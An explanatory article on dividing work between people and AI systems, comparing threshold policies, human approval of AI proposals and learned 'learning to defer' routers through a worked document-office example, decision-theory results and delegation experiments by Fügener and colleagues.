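# Dividing work between people and AI: rules set by people or routing decided by AI

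## What are the three ways to decide who handles a case?

Many organizations divide work such as reading mammograms, moderating comments or entering insurance claims between people and an AI system. Each item must be assigned to one or the other. An *allocation* is the assignment of a case, task or decision to a person or an AI system. An *allocation policy* is the rule that determines who handles a case based on the available facts about it, and the *router* is the component that decides who handles each case.

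Three designs are common. In a *threshold policy*, people set a cutoff on a score and the AI applies it to each case. In *proposal and approval*, the AI suggests an allocation or an action, and a person accepts or rejects it. In *automatic routing*, an AI system allocates each case using learned criteria or its own judgment, without human approval.

The problem predates AI, and engineers who design cockpits and control rooms call it function allocation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces its usual starting point to a list that Fitts edited in 1951. In that list, people were better at improvising, judging and reasoning inductively, and machines were better at speed, repetition and deduction. A designer gave each function to whichever side was better at it. Other designers automated everything they could and left people the rest, or compared the cost of the machine with the cost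 of an operator. All of these methods fix the division once, during design. Inagaki objects that an operator who is better than the machine in the morning may be worse after a long shift or under time pressure, so designers must ask "who does what and when". Dividing work case by case is one way to address this.

### A document office

In an invented example, an AI and human clerks in an office must check 1,000 documents between them. Of these, 600 are clean, 240 are handwritten and 160 are damaged scans.

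The American postal service has run a real office of this kind since the 1990s. When a sorting machine cannot read an address, it sends an image to a remote encoding center. There, according to NALC, the letter carriers' union, a keyer deciphers the address and types in codes that send the letter on its way. People still get what the machine cannot read, but that is now a much smaller share of the work. According to USPS (2024), the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses in the 1990s and can now read about 99 percent. The service once had 55 centers and since 2014 has had one, in Salt Lake City, which still receives about 2.3 million images a day.

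For example, the AI reads the house number in a handwritten change-of-address letter as 17 and gives it a *confidence score* of 0.80, its estimate of the probability that the reading is right. Commercial document readers routinely produce such scores. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* explains that a prediction with a score of 0.95 is likely correct 19 times out of 20, and suggests using the score to decide whether to accept a reading automatically or flag it for a person.

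That explanation holds only if the scores have good *calibration*, meaning that confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. The office can check this by having clerks reread a few hundred documents that scored near 0.80. If only 65% of the AI's answers are right, it is overconfident, and any rule built on the score will let through more errors than its makers expected. Calibration describes groups of answers, so the clerk can't use it to determine whether this particular 17 is really an 11.

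A *deferral* occurs when the AI passes a case to a person. An *override* occurs when a person reverses an allocation in a single case, as when a supervisor takes the letter out of the AI's pile and gives it to a clerk. A clerk who receives the letter and corrects the answer from 17 to 11 has not overridden anything, because the letter was hers to read.

### The letter under a threshold policy

Before any document arrives, the office manager sets a cutoff of 0.90. The AI then reads the letter and computes a score of 0.80. Because the score is below the cutoff, software puts the letter in a clerk's queue without anyone's approval. A supervisor can still override the assignment for that letter, and the manager can stop all such assignments by moving the cutoff. The record needs to include only the score, the cutoff in force that day, the destination and the clerk's answer. Anyone with those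 four items can repeat the decision and get the same result.

Amazon Augmented AI, a service from Amazon's cloud-computing arm AWS, works this way. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI Documentation*, a customer sets a confidence threshold, which they can adjust at any time, and the service sends only the predictions below it to human reviewers. AWS gives the example of a 99% threshold for Social Security numbers and a lower one for less important fields. AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Textract* says customers can also send a form to a reviewer when a particular field is missing, or send a random sample of forms regardless of their scores. The service is closed to new customers from July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*.

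The theory behind the cutoff comes from research on classifiers with a *reject option*, which are programs that may decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and handing a case to a person costs a smaller amount, λ. If the AI is right with probability p, keeping the case costs 1 − p on average. The AI should therefore keep the case when 1 − p is less than λ, or equivalently, when p is above 1 − λ. A manager who thinks a clerk's time on one letter costs a tenth as much as an error would set the cutoff at 0.90.

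*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. In ambiguity rejection, the input is unclear, like a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, like a form from a foreign registry. A single score may work badly for both. Microsoft's software reports a separate score for how closely a document resembles the training set, and an office could set a second cutoff on that score.

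People can also write rules about the cases themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people chose keywords that marked which online comments a moderation model could be trusted to judge. After deployment, the model affected only comments containing those words. In the document office, an equivalent rule would be that the AI keeps typed invoices and never keeps handwritten letters. Such a rule works like a cutoff, since people choose it beforehand and software applies it to every case.

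### The letter under proposal and approval

Here the AI reads the letter, computes the same 0.80, and suggests on a clerk's screen either entering house number 17 or passing the letter to the handwriting desk. Nothing happens until the clerk answers, and she can stop the assignment by pressing "no". Under the cutoff rule, no one, including the manager, could do that for an individual letter without stepping in specially. The record holds the suggestion, her answer, her name and the time, but it need not include a reason for the suggestion or the answer.

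Either the developers wrote the criteria for the suggestion, or the AI learned them from the data the developers trained it on. The clerk sees the resulting suggestions one letter at a time.

Human-factors researchers commonly place this design on a scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. The scale runs from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it acts and ignores the human. At level 5, in the version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead, so a clerk who is away and doesn't respond is treated as having consented. Inagaki puts the boundary of final human authority between these two levels.

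The drawback is that a person must look at every case. Lai and colleagues accept this for judges deciding on bail but reject it for comment moderation, where there are many decisions and each matters little. The document office falls between the two, and 1,000 glances may or may not be worth a person's time.

### The letter under automatic routing

A learned router takes into account how good the person is, which a plain cutoff ignores. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced this approach as *learning to defer* in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model can answer or output PASS, which leaves the case to an outside decision-maker, and they train it to reduce the whole system's errors. In their example, a program is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma. A plain reject option would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer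 despite its low confidence.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) writes the ideal rule compactly. For a case x, with true answer y and the expert's answer m, the router defers when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x).

The left side is the probability that the expert gets this case right. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is the highest accuracy the AI can reach from its input. For the letter, the router might estimate 0.80 for itself and 0.95 for a clerk, and send it to the clerk. For a badly damaged scan, it might estimate 0.55 for itself and 0.50 for the clerk, and keep it. A cutoff of 0.90 would have sent both to the clerk.

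The AI computes the scores, including one about the clerk. People chose the training data and decided which errors to count, but no person wrote the rule. No person reviews the assignment before it takes effect, and a clerk can stop it only if the office has built in an override. The log can show where the letter went and the two estimates, but the reasons for those estimates are inside a trained model. In *Task delegation from AI to humans*, Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) count this opacity among the main tensions when an AI hands tasks to people, because the person receiving the work cannot inspect the rule that assigned it.

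### Deciding a case and deciding the policy

The three walks through the office involve two levels of authority. Someone or something must decide who reads a particular letter, and must also set the policy for which letters go to whom from now on. These two levels are easy to confuse, but they can belong to different people or systems.

An AI can apply a rule to every item without controlling the rule. Under the cutoff of 0.90, software assigns all 1,000 documents, but the manager still controls how the work is divided because she can change the cutoff. A person can likewise approve or refuse every item without controlling the policy. Suppose the AI keeps proposing to read damaged scans that it should pass to a person. The clerk can refuse all 160 proposals, but if her refusals don't change how the AI routes documents, she will see similar proposals the next day.

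This separation arose in public administration before it arose in machine learning. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes large executive agencies where officials once had wide discretion in dealing with individual clients. As the agencies computerized, system analysts and software designers became the key actors, and in some areas the officials who had dealt with the public disappeared. Inagaki makes the same point about cockpits, where a computer can in principle apply written rules for when control should shift without the operator's help. He adds that computers fail and that a common principle in his field gives the human final authority, so having a rule does not settle who should apply it.

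You therefore can't identify the design from a diagram of where cases go. Guggenberger and colleagues describe a breast-screening product from the company Vara in which the AI's high-certainty assessments take effect automatically and a radiologist gets the rest. They treat it as a case of AI delegating to humans. But if a clinic chose the level of certainty, the product would be a threshold policy in the sense used here, because the clinic would control the division. Conversely, Madras and colleagues describe a simple model that answers "no" below one cutoff, answers "yes" above a higher one, and passes on everything in between. A manager might write the same kind of rule, but here an algorithm finds both cutoffs from data. This is automatic routing unless a person reviews and fixes the cutoffs.

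### Permission prompts and mixed forms

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The agent does the whole programming task, but each action it takes is a separate case, because somebody or something must decide whether to allow it. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe approval in both Claude Code (Anthropic's agent) and Codex (OpenAI's) as determining which actions pause for a human decision and which proceed.

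Claude Code contains all three designs in some form. Its Manual mode uses proposal and approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program stops and asks the user before most actions that change files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users can also write rules that allow an action, forbid it, or make the program always ask first. According to Anthropic, the program checks the rules that forbid first, then those that make it ask, then those that allow, and enforces them whatever the model attempts. These rules contain no score, but they work like a threshold policy in that people write them and software applies them.

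A developer can decide a single case or set a rule from the same prompt, with one keystroke either way. Answering "yes" decides only that case, while answering "yes, and don't ask again" to a test command saves a rule that covers that family of commands in every future session in the same project.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. This is close to automatic routing, but within limits that people set. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the user's permission rules still apply before the second model judges anything, except that the program sets aside allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code through. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Similarly, an office could require a clerk for every document above a certain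 sum and let a router divide the rest.

Anthropic made a policy decision when it changed its default. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. For developers who had never chosen a mode, this moved thousands of future decisions about whether an action should go ahead from a person to a model, though those developers could switch back.

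### Five tests

Comparing the designs takes more than one measure, because a design can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is the share of the 1,000 documents that end up right, whoever read them. Speed includes both the time a letter waits for a person and the time it takes to read. Auditability is whether someone outside the process can later find out why a letter went to a clerk. Drift is change over time in the cases, the model, the people or the policy that makes an allocation work less well. For example, a cutoff from the 1990s would work badly for today's address readers. Revisability is whether the people responsible can change the division of labor itself. To do so, they need authority over the policy, a way to notice that it has gone wrong, and clerks who can still do the work the office wants to give back to them.

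## When can a rule set by people match a learned router?

Accuracy is the easiest of the five tests to define, because decision theory identifies the best place to send each case. We can then work out on paper when a manager's rule meets that standard.

Take one document, x. Let p(x) be the probability that the AI gets it right and q(x) the probability that a clerk does. Let c be the cost of the clerk's time, counted in errors, so that c = 0.1 means ten checks cost as much as one wrong document. As before, keeping the document costs 1 − p(x) on average. Giving it to a clerk costs 1 − q(x) + c, so the clerk is the cheaper choice exactly when

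q(x) − c > p(x).

This is the learned router's rule with the cost of the clerk's time added. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two programs, one that is cheap to run and answers first, and an expensive one that it can call on. The same reasoning holds if the expensive one is a person. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for any measure of loss, so an office could count a misread sum of money more heavily than a misspelt street. According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), when there are several clerks and no charge for their time, the best rule compares the AI with whichever clerk is most likely to be right on that document. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, q also depends on the date,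 since people's reliability changes.

Nobody in a real office knows p(x) or q(x), so the manager and the router both work from estimates. They differ mainly in how they handle q(x), which a cutoff on the AI's confidence leaves out.

### When one cutoff is enough

A rule can leave out q(x) without harm if q(x) is the same for every document. If clerks are right on 90% of documents of every kind and their time is free, the best rule is to send them every document with p(x) below 0.90, and no router could improve on that cutoff. If clerks have the same accuracy q on everything and their time costs c, the best cutoff is q − c.

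Chow's rule keeps a case when p is above 1 − λ. Here λ has to cover the clerk's mistakes as well as her time, so λ = (1 − q) + c. A manager who sets λ at 0.10 because a clerk's time costs a tenth as much as an error has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that clerks never make mistakes. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that Chow's classical rule is the special case in which this assumption holds.

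A cutoff can be optimal even if clerks' accuracy varies. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it matches the best rule, however much of the work goes to people, if ranking cases by the AI's probability of being right, p(x), gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the person, p(x) − q(x). So a cutoff can still be optimal when clerks do worse on hard documents, as long as the AI's accuracy falls faster than theirs.

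A cutoff based on the first party's confidence can fall short when the second party is a specialist. In one experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues let a small image classifier pass pictures to a larger one. When the larger model had trained on every kind of image, a confidence cutoff did about as well as a rule that also used the larger model's confidence. When the larger model had trained on all the dog pictures but only 4% or 2% of the others, the cutoff still sent it whatever the small model found hard, dogs or not, and was less accurate than the other rule. Cutoffs also did badly when some of the training labels were random, because the small model passed on cases where the larger one could only guess too. These experiments involved no people, but the same mathematics applies to clerks who read handwriting well and damaged scans badly, because they are specialists in the same sense.

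Errors in the AI's scores matter only when they carry a score across the cutoff for handing a case to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the penalty for a handover is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8, and whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. But Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits this finding to Fumera and colleagues, who proposed several cutoffs tied to the different classes of answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty varies from case to case, so the cutoff varies too.

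A manager can also give each type of document its own cutoff. If clerks' accuracy differs between types but not within them, the best cutoff for each type is the clerks' accuracy on that type minus c. A threshold policy can therefore match a learned router whenever people's strengths and weaknesses vary by categories that the manager can identify, and she has measured those strengths and weaknesses.

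### The document office worked through

Suppose the AI in the document office is well calibrated and gives every document of one type the same score. The office has tested both the AI and the clerks on all three types:

| Documents | AI gets right | Clerks get right | Effect of sending one document to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 clean | 97% (582) | 90% (540) | −0.07 |
| 240 handwritten | 75% (180) | 87.5% (210) | +0.125 |
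| 160 damaged | 60% (96) | 50% (80) | −0.10 |
| All 1,000 | 858 | 830 | |

The AI has its lowest score on damaged scans, but the last column shows that its advantage over the clerks is also largest there. Ranking by confidence therefore puts damaged scans first in line for a human check, when ranking by benefit would put them last.

With a cutoff of 0.80, the AI keeps the clean documents and the clerks get the other 400. The clerks add 30 to the total on the handwriting and lose 16 on the scans, so it rises from 858 to 872. Moving the cutoff doesn't help. Any cutoff between 0.75 and 0.97 produces the same division. A cutoff between 0.60 and 0.75 sends the clerks only the damaged scans, which is the worst use of them, and the total drops to 842.

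A router that uses both accuracies sends the clerks only the handwritten documents. It gets 888 right with 240 human checks, which is 16 more right and 160 fewer checks than with the cutoff alone. But a manager can get the same result by keeping the cutoff of 0.80 and adding one exception, that damaged scans stay with the AI.

| Policy | Human checks | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 858 |
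| Clerks alone | 1,000 | 830 |
| Cutoff of 0.80 | 400 | 872 |
| Router that knows both accuracies | 240 | 888 |
| Cutoff of 0.80, damaged scans stay with the AI | 240 | 888 |
| 240 checks, least confident documents first | 240 | 852 |

Charging for the clerks' time makes the plain cutoff look worse. If a check costs a tenth as much as an error, the 400 checks cost as much as 40 errors, and the cutoff is worth 832 documents, well below the AI alone. The router and the exception are each worth 864. A manager who assumed that clerks are always right and applied Chow's rule at that price would set the cutoff at 0.90, send the same 400 documents to the clerks, and do worse than if she had sent none. Once a check costs more than an eighth as much as an error, even the handwritten documents should stay with the AI.

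The exception depends on knowing that clerks do worse than the AI on damaged scans, which is easy to get wrong. If the true gap is ten percentage points, a test of 100 damaged scans estimates it with a standard error of about seven points, assuming the clerks' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The office could easily find no gap, or one in the wrong direction. A learned router has the same problem on a larger scale, because it estimates such gaps for many narrower groups, each with less data.

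### Too few clerks

Now suppose the office can pay for only 240 checks. The obvious plan, giving clerks the documents the AI is least sure of, gets 852 documents right, six fewer than the AI alone. The clerks check all 160 damaged scans and 80 of the handwritten documents. On the scans they get 80 right where the AI would have got 96, a loss of 16. On the handwritten documents they get 70 right where the AI would have got 60, a gain of 10.

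A low score shows that the AI is likely to be wrong, but a clerk may be likely to be wrong too. This order starts clerks on the documents they handle worst, so having a few clerks is worse than having none. After 160 checks, the total has fallen to 842. Each handwritten document checked after that adds an average of an eighth of a document to the total, so the office needs 288 checks just to match the AI working alone.

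In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) study *triage*, the division of cases between a model and people, when people can handle at most a share b of the cases. They prove that, for any fixed model, the best policy ranks cases by how much the model's expected loss exceeds the person's, and sends those above a threshold t to people. If b is large enough, t is zero and people get every case on which they are expected to do better. Otherwise, t rises until the share of cases above it is within b.

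In the office, the differences are 0.125 for handwritten documents, −0.07 for clean ones and −0.10 for damaged ones. A cap of 240 is just large enough to cover all the handwritten documents. With a cap of 100, the office should send 100 handwritten documents and can expect about 870 right answers. Sending the 100 documents with the lowest confidence would give 848.

The threshold t has the same effect as the cost c, since a shortage of clerks limits how many cases are passed on, just as charging for their time would. Jitkrittum and colleagues also note that, under mild assumptions, for every limit on the share of cases passed on, some cost gives the same rule.

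So the best policy is still a cutoff that a person can set, but it now applies to the person's expected advantage over the AI. Software can learn this advantage score while a manager moves the cutoff as staffing changes. Soen and colleagues propose a method that works roughly this way. It leaves the AI model unchanged, learns only a score for deferral, and lets the user change the share of deferred cases without retraining. In their experiments, it was competitive with common alternatives and held up better across different kinds of corrupted data.

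A fixed cap ignores clerks' queues. A document worth sending to an idle clerk may not be worth sending to one with a two-day backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this by penalizing the wait as well as the review, and compares its method with the best policy under the same queue. It also describes earlier work by Alves and colleagues, who gave each expert an individual workload limit and assigned cases using estimates of each expert's errors. A manager could imitate routing that accounts for the queue with a rule such as "if more than 50 documents are waiting, send only handwritten ones". Setting the number well is harder, because each document she sends delays the ones behind it.

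### What a router needs to know about people

Learning-to-defer methods try to estimate from data how likely a person is to make a mistake on a given case. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version by Raghu and colleagues. It trains an AI classifier to be as accurate as possible, trains a second model to predict when people make mistakes, and sends each case to whichever side has the lower predicted chance of error. Other methods train the classifier and the router together.

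Each training example needs the features of the case, a person's answer, and the correct answer. The two answers must come from different sources, or the person would always appear to be right. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the correct answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the human answer from a radiologist outside that group. They note that such data is expensive. In the document office, clerks would have to read a sample of clean documents and damaged scans that no sensible policy would send them, and somebody more reliable than a clerk would have to determine the correct readings.

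One human answer per case may be too few because people disagree with each other. Okati and colleagues show that replacing people's different answers with their average gives a biased estimate of the loss. If two clerks read a sum as 90 and 110 and the true figure is 100, their average is correct although both clerks are wrong. Okati and colleagues ran their experiments on 24,783 tweets, each labeled for hate speech by three to five people, and 10,000 pictures of galaxies, each labeled by more than 30 people. These were among the few public datasets they could find that were large enough and had several human answers per item.

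Ordinary business records are a poor substitute. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of small loans, where records show the profit or loss at the interest rate the lender offered but not at other rates. If staff always make the same choice in a certain kind of case, the records can't show whether a different choice would have been better. Gao and colleagues partly get around this by treating very consistent choices as a sign of expertise, which is reasonable in some trades but risky in others.

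An office that already divides its work similarly lacks a full comparison between people and AI, because it has no human answers for the cases the AI handled and often no AI answers for the cases people handled. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has to learn with this gap, since it gets human feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after a delay. It learns how accurate a language model is at each level of the model's stated confidence. This is a smaller task than full learning to defer, and amounts to recalibrating the score to which a cutoff is applied.

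More data about people helps only if their mistakes follow a pattern. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that when the second party's errors are unpredictable, a learned rule can do no better than assume the same error rate everywhere, which reduces it to a plain confidence cutoff. A learned rule can also find patterns that aren't there. In the dog experiment, when the specialist had also seen 8% of the other pictures and its strengths were less clear-cut, one learned rule fitted its training data well but failed on new pictures, even though it was a very small network. In an office where people's strengths are similarly unclear, a manager's crude rule may well be safer.

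### An AI trained for the cases it keeps

So far the AI has been fixed and only the allocation has varied. A router can gain a further advantage over a rule written around an off-the-shelf model if the router's developers also train the AI for the share of the work it will get.

Okati and colleagues prove that a model trained to do all the work can be the wrong one to pair with people. A model with limited flexibility has to trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others. During training, each case pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the loss on that case (given by the gradient of the loss), and training ends when the pushes cancel out. If people take over some of the cases, the pushes from the remaining ones usually don't cancel. The developers could then adjust the model to be more accurate on the cases it keeps, while making it less accurate on the cases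 people handle.

Okati and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 72 data points that follow two curves, using a model that can learn only one. A model trained to handle every case had an average loss of 0.0053 when it worked alone and 0.0020 with the best division of cases for that model. A specialized model, trained together with its own division, reached 0.0009. But when they combined the specialized model with the division designed for the first model, the loss was 0.0031, worse than the first model's loss with the same division.

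That last figure matters to anyone who might change the allocation later. A specialized model hasn't learned the cases that people handle, so a manager who reassigns those cases to it can't expect good answers until somebody retrains it. Mozannar and colleagues warn of the same effect in their own method and offer a setting that makes the model learn the deferred cases as well.

On the tweets and galaxies, Okati and colleagues' method made fewer errors than four alternatives at every staffing level they tried. In both tests, the annotators' most common answer counted as correct, so a human "error" meant a disagreement with the other annotators. The human answers also came from stored labels, and the researchers call for trials in a real application.

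Methods for finding a good pair of model and router can fail even when a perfect and simple pair exists. Mozannar and colleagues tested earlier methods, including that of Okati and colleagues, on artificial data with such a solution. One flat boundary separates the cases that the person always gets right from the rest, and a second separates the two possible answers among the rest. None of the methods they tried came close to zero error. Several have mathematical guarantees, but these apply only when training can choose among all possible functions, not when it is limited to flat boundaries.

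Without a person involved, a computer can quickly find a flat boundary that separates two classes, if one exists. When a person shares the work, the computer must find both a classifier and a router, each with a flat boundary. Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a perfect pair exists, under the standard assumption that two classes of computing problems, NP and RP, are different. In the proof, the person always answers "no", so the team answers "yes" only when the router keeps the case for the classifier and the classifier answers "yes". Those cases lie in the overlap of two regions with flat boundaries, and finding two such regions from examples is already known to be hard.

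This result describes the worst case, which most offices won't face. Mozannar and colleagues built an exact solver for problems of moderate size and a faster training method for larger ones, and both got near zero error on the artificial data. In a noisier version, where the best possible error was 7.5%, the exact solver reached 11.2%, the faster method 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real datasets the faster method was only about as good as the best of the older ones, so the older methods may be less fragile in practice than the artificial tests suggest. Still, nobody selling a learned router can promise in general that training has found the best one, while a manager with three document types can check every possible division by hand.

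### Distinctions people can see

The exception for damaged scans worked because the manager could tell which scans were damaged. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study what happens when people can't see the distinctions that matter. In their model, a person decides whether to hand a decision to an AI that then acts without review. She sees some features of the situation and the AI sees others. Situations that look the same to her form a category, and she has to treat them alike, even if the AI does well on half of them and badly on the other half.

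The same limit applies to a rule written in advance. Suppose that half of the damaged scans in the office come from one faulty scanner, and that only the files' technical data show which ones. Clerks read 80% of the faulty scanner's scans correctly and 20% of the other damaged scans, which still averages 50%, while the AI reads 60% of each group correctly. A router that uses the technical data would send the clerks those 80 scans from the faulty scanner as well and get 904 right with 320 checks. A manager who knows only "damaged" and "not damaged" can't get more than 888 right. If somebody shows her what the router has found, she can write "scans from the third machine go to a clerk" and match the router's result. An office could use a learned router to discover such distinctions without letting it assign any documents.

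People's categories also affect which AI is best for them. Greenwood and colleagues give an example with a grid of 16 equally likely situations, in which the person sees only the row and the AI sees only the column. The right action is a number, and the loss is the squared distance from it. In the third row the right action is always 40, so the person handles that row perfectly. An AI designed for all 16 situations has to allow for that row in every column, which makes its answers worse in the other three rows. The person hands those three rows to the AI, and the team's average loss is 54.5. If the AI is designed for only those three rows, the person still hands them over, and the average loss falls to about 5.3.

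According to Greenwood and colleagues, the gap between the best standalone AI and the best partner can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best partner is computationally hard in general, but manageable in some cases, such as when the person or the AI sees only a few features. A designer can also watch which cases people hand over, retrain the AI on those, and repeat until another round brings no improvement. The resulting design isn't always the best one, but it often did quite well in the researchers' simulations. The model assumes that people know in which categories the AI outperforms them, which needs to be tested in experiments.

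A learned router can also assign cases wrongly. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a router reaches the best allocation only if it can identify exactly the cases on which the person does better. The more finely the person's skill varies between cases, the finer the distinctions the router must make. At the extreme, it would need so much information about the person's answers that it could replace her.

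When the AI already gets everything it can out of its input, a person can do better only by knowing something the input doesn't contain. A router that works from the same input lacks that information too, so it has to rely on the person's average performance on cases that look alike. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such a router can't in general match one that also has the person's information. It can do so only if the extra information never changes whether the person or the AI is the better choice.

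In the office, suppose clerks have an older paper file for 40 of the 160 damaged scans. They get 95% right with the file and 35% without it, which again averages 50%. The router treats the 160 damaged scans as one group, and because clerks do worse than the AI on that group on average, it leaves them all to the AI. A manager who knew about the files could quickly write a rule that sends those 40 to a clerk, which would get 902 right with 280 checks.

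Nalisnick and colleagues find that hidden knowledge is much less of a problem for systems that combine a person's answer with the AI's on every case, because the person's answer reflects some of what she knows. In the office, a clerk would then have to read all 1,000 documents. Letting clerks pull documents out of the AI's pile would take less work, but they would need a way to see what was in the pile.

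## Who divided the cases best in experiments?

The manager of the document office had test results for the clerks and the AI on every type of document, but someone deciding whether to keep a single case or hand it over usually has only a sense of whether she can do it. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, tested how well people divide work on that basis and compared the result with a division based on an AI's confidence score. The experiments ran between 2018 and 2021 with an image classifier from 2016, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because both divisions used the same images and the same AI.

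### People and the AI as delegators

Participants sorted 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects into ten classes, such as a breed of dog, with 13 example pictures of each class on the screen. In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them five cents per correct answer on top of a base fee.

One group of 149 people worked without the AI. Another 154 could delegate an image to the AI by pressing a button. The AI's answer then counted as theirs, and they earned the five cents if it was right. They knew the AI's overall accuracy from the start, but they never saw its answers. In a third arrangement, which the researchers call inversion, the AI kept some images and passed the rest to a person.

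| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that passed some images to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation, chosen with hindsight | 89.9% |

The last row counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. No real policy could reliably reach that figure, because doing so requires knowing the answers.

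When people could delegate images to the AI, their accuracy rose by about two points, which could be due to chance. They would have done better by delegating all 100 images. When the AI passed images to people, accuracy was ten points higher than the AI's alone, even though people were less accurate than the AI on average. Only three of the 146 person-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

These percentages come from the working paper. The abstract of the published article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), gives no figures but also reports that people and AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI delegated.

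### The cutoff behind the 87%

The 146 people in the inversion group classified all 100 images without any input from the AI, just as the people working alone did. The researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards, using the person's answer where the AI's score for its best answer was below 0.717 and the AI's answer otherwise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the AI was a better manager than the people were.

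The researchers set the cutoff at 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who had worked alone, and applied it to every image. The winning arrangement was therefore a threshold policy, in which the AI supplied the scores and people set the rule. Decision theory recommends the same cutoff when people are equally accurate on every case and their time costs nothing.

The 87% is evidence that a fixed cutoff on a good score can beat people's judgment of one image at a time. It is not evidence for automatic routing, because no AI in this experiment chose its own allocation policy.

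The cutoff didn't have to be exact. Fügener and colleagues report accuracy above 84% for cutoffs from 0.65 to 0.81, which covers the middle half of people's scores. A manager who misjudged her staff's average by several points would still have kept at least seven of the ten points of accuracy gained.

The same kind of rule also worked when the AI was much weaker. In a later experiment, the researchers lowered the resolution of the images, and the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. A new group of people averaged 48.1% on their own. Another group could delegate images to the AI, but handed over only 7.6% of them and reached 51.2%. When the researchers simulated different cutoffs using the answers of the people who worked alone, every cutoff below 0.95 gave higher accuracy than either the people or the AI alone. The best cutoff was about 0.50, close to the people's average accuracy, and gave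 roughly 63%.

In both experiments people gave their answers live, but nobody worked through a set containing only images that were difficult for the AI. Such a set might be more tiring than a mixed one, or more interesting. The calculation also ignores the cost of people's time.

### Why people delegated the wrong images

To find out what had gone wrong, Fügener and colleagues split the images by how many unaided people had classified them correctly. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people got right, people sensibly delegated the harder ones more often. According to the researchers' fitted line, about 18% of people delegated the hardest images in this group, and about 2% delegated images that everyone got right.

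On the 41 harder images, people handed over the image 17 to 19% of the time, whether most of them could classify it or almost nobody could.

They might have lacked a good rule for delegating, been reluctant to use the AI, or been unable to tell which images they would get wrong. A second study, with 453 people, tested these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate any image they rated below 4. For a third group, software delegated those images automatically.

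| Group | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who had the rule explained to them delegated more than twice as often, but their accuracy rose by less than three points, so reluctance to use the AI can't explain much of the inaccuracy under free delegation. Only the enforced rule produced a statistically significant gain over free delegation, and that gain was barely significant. Neither the explained nor the enforced rule did reliably better than the AI alone.

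In the first group, people were more accurate on the images they kept when they gave higher certainty ratings. They were right on 43% of those rated 1, and on 52%, 68% and 87% of those rated 2, 3 and 4. But on the harder images, people's average certainty had no measurable relation to their accuracy. The researchers say people lacked metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what one knows. They conclude that people consistently followed their own sense of difficulty, and that this sense was wrong for the hard images.

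The enforced rule was a threshold policy in which the researchers set the cutoff and software applied it. Participants could avoid it only by overstating their certainty, which Fügener and colleagues suspect some did. The policy behind the 87% had the same form but used the AI's score instead of the person's rating, and the two results are almost ten points apart. Both policies used the same images and the same AI, so most of the difference came from the quality of the score.

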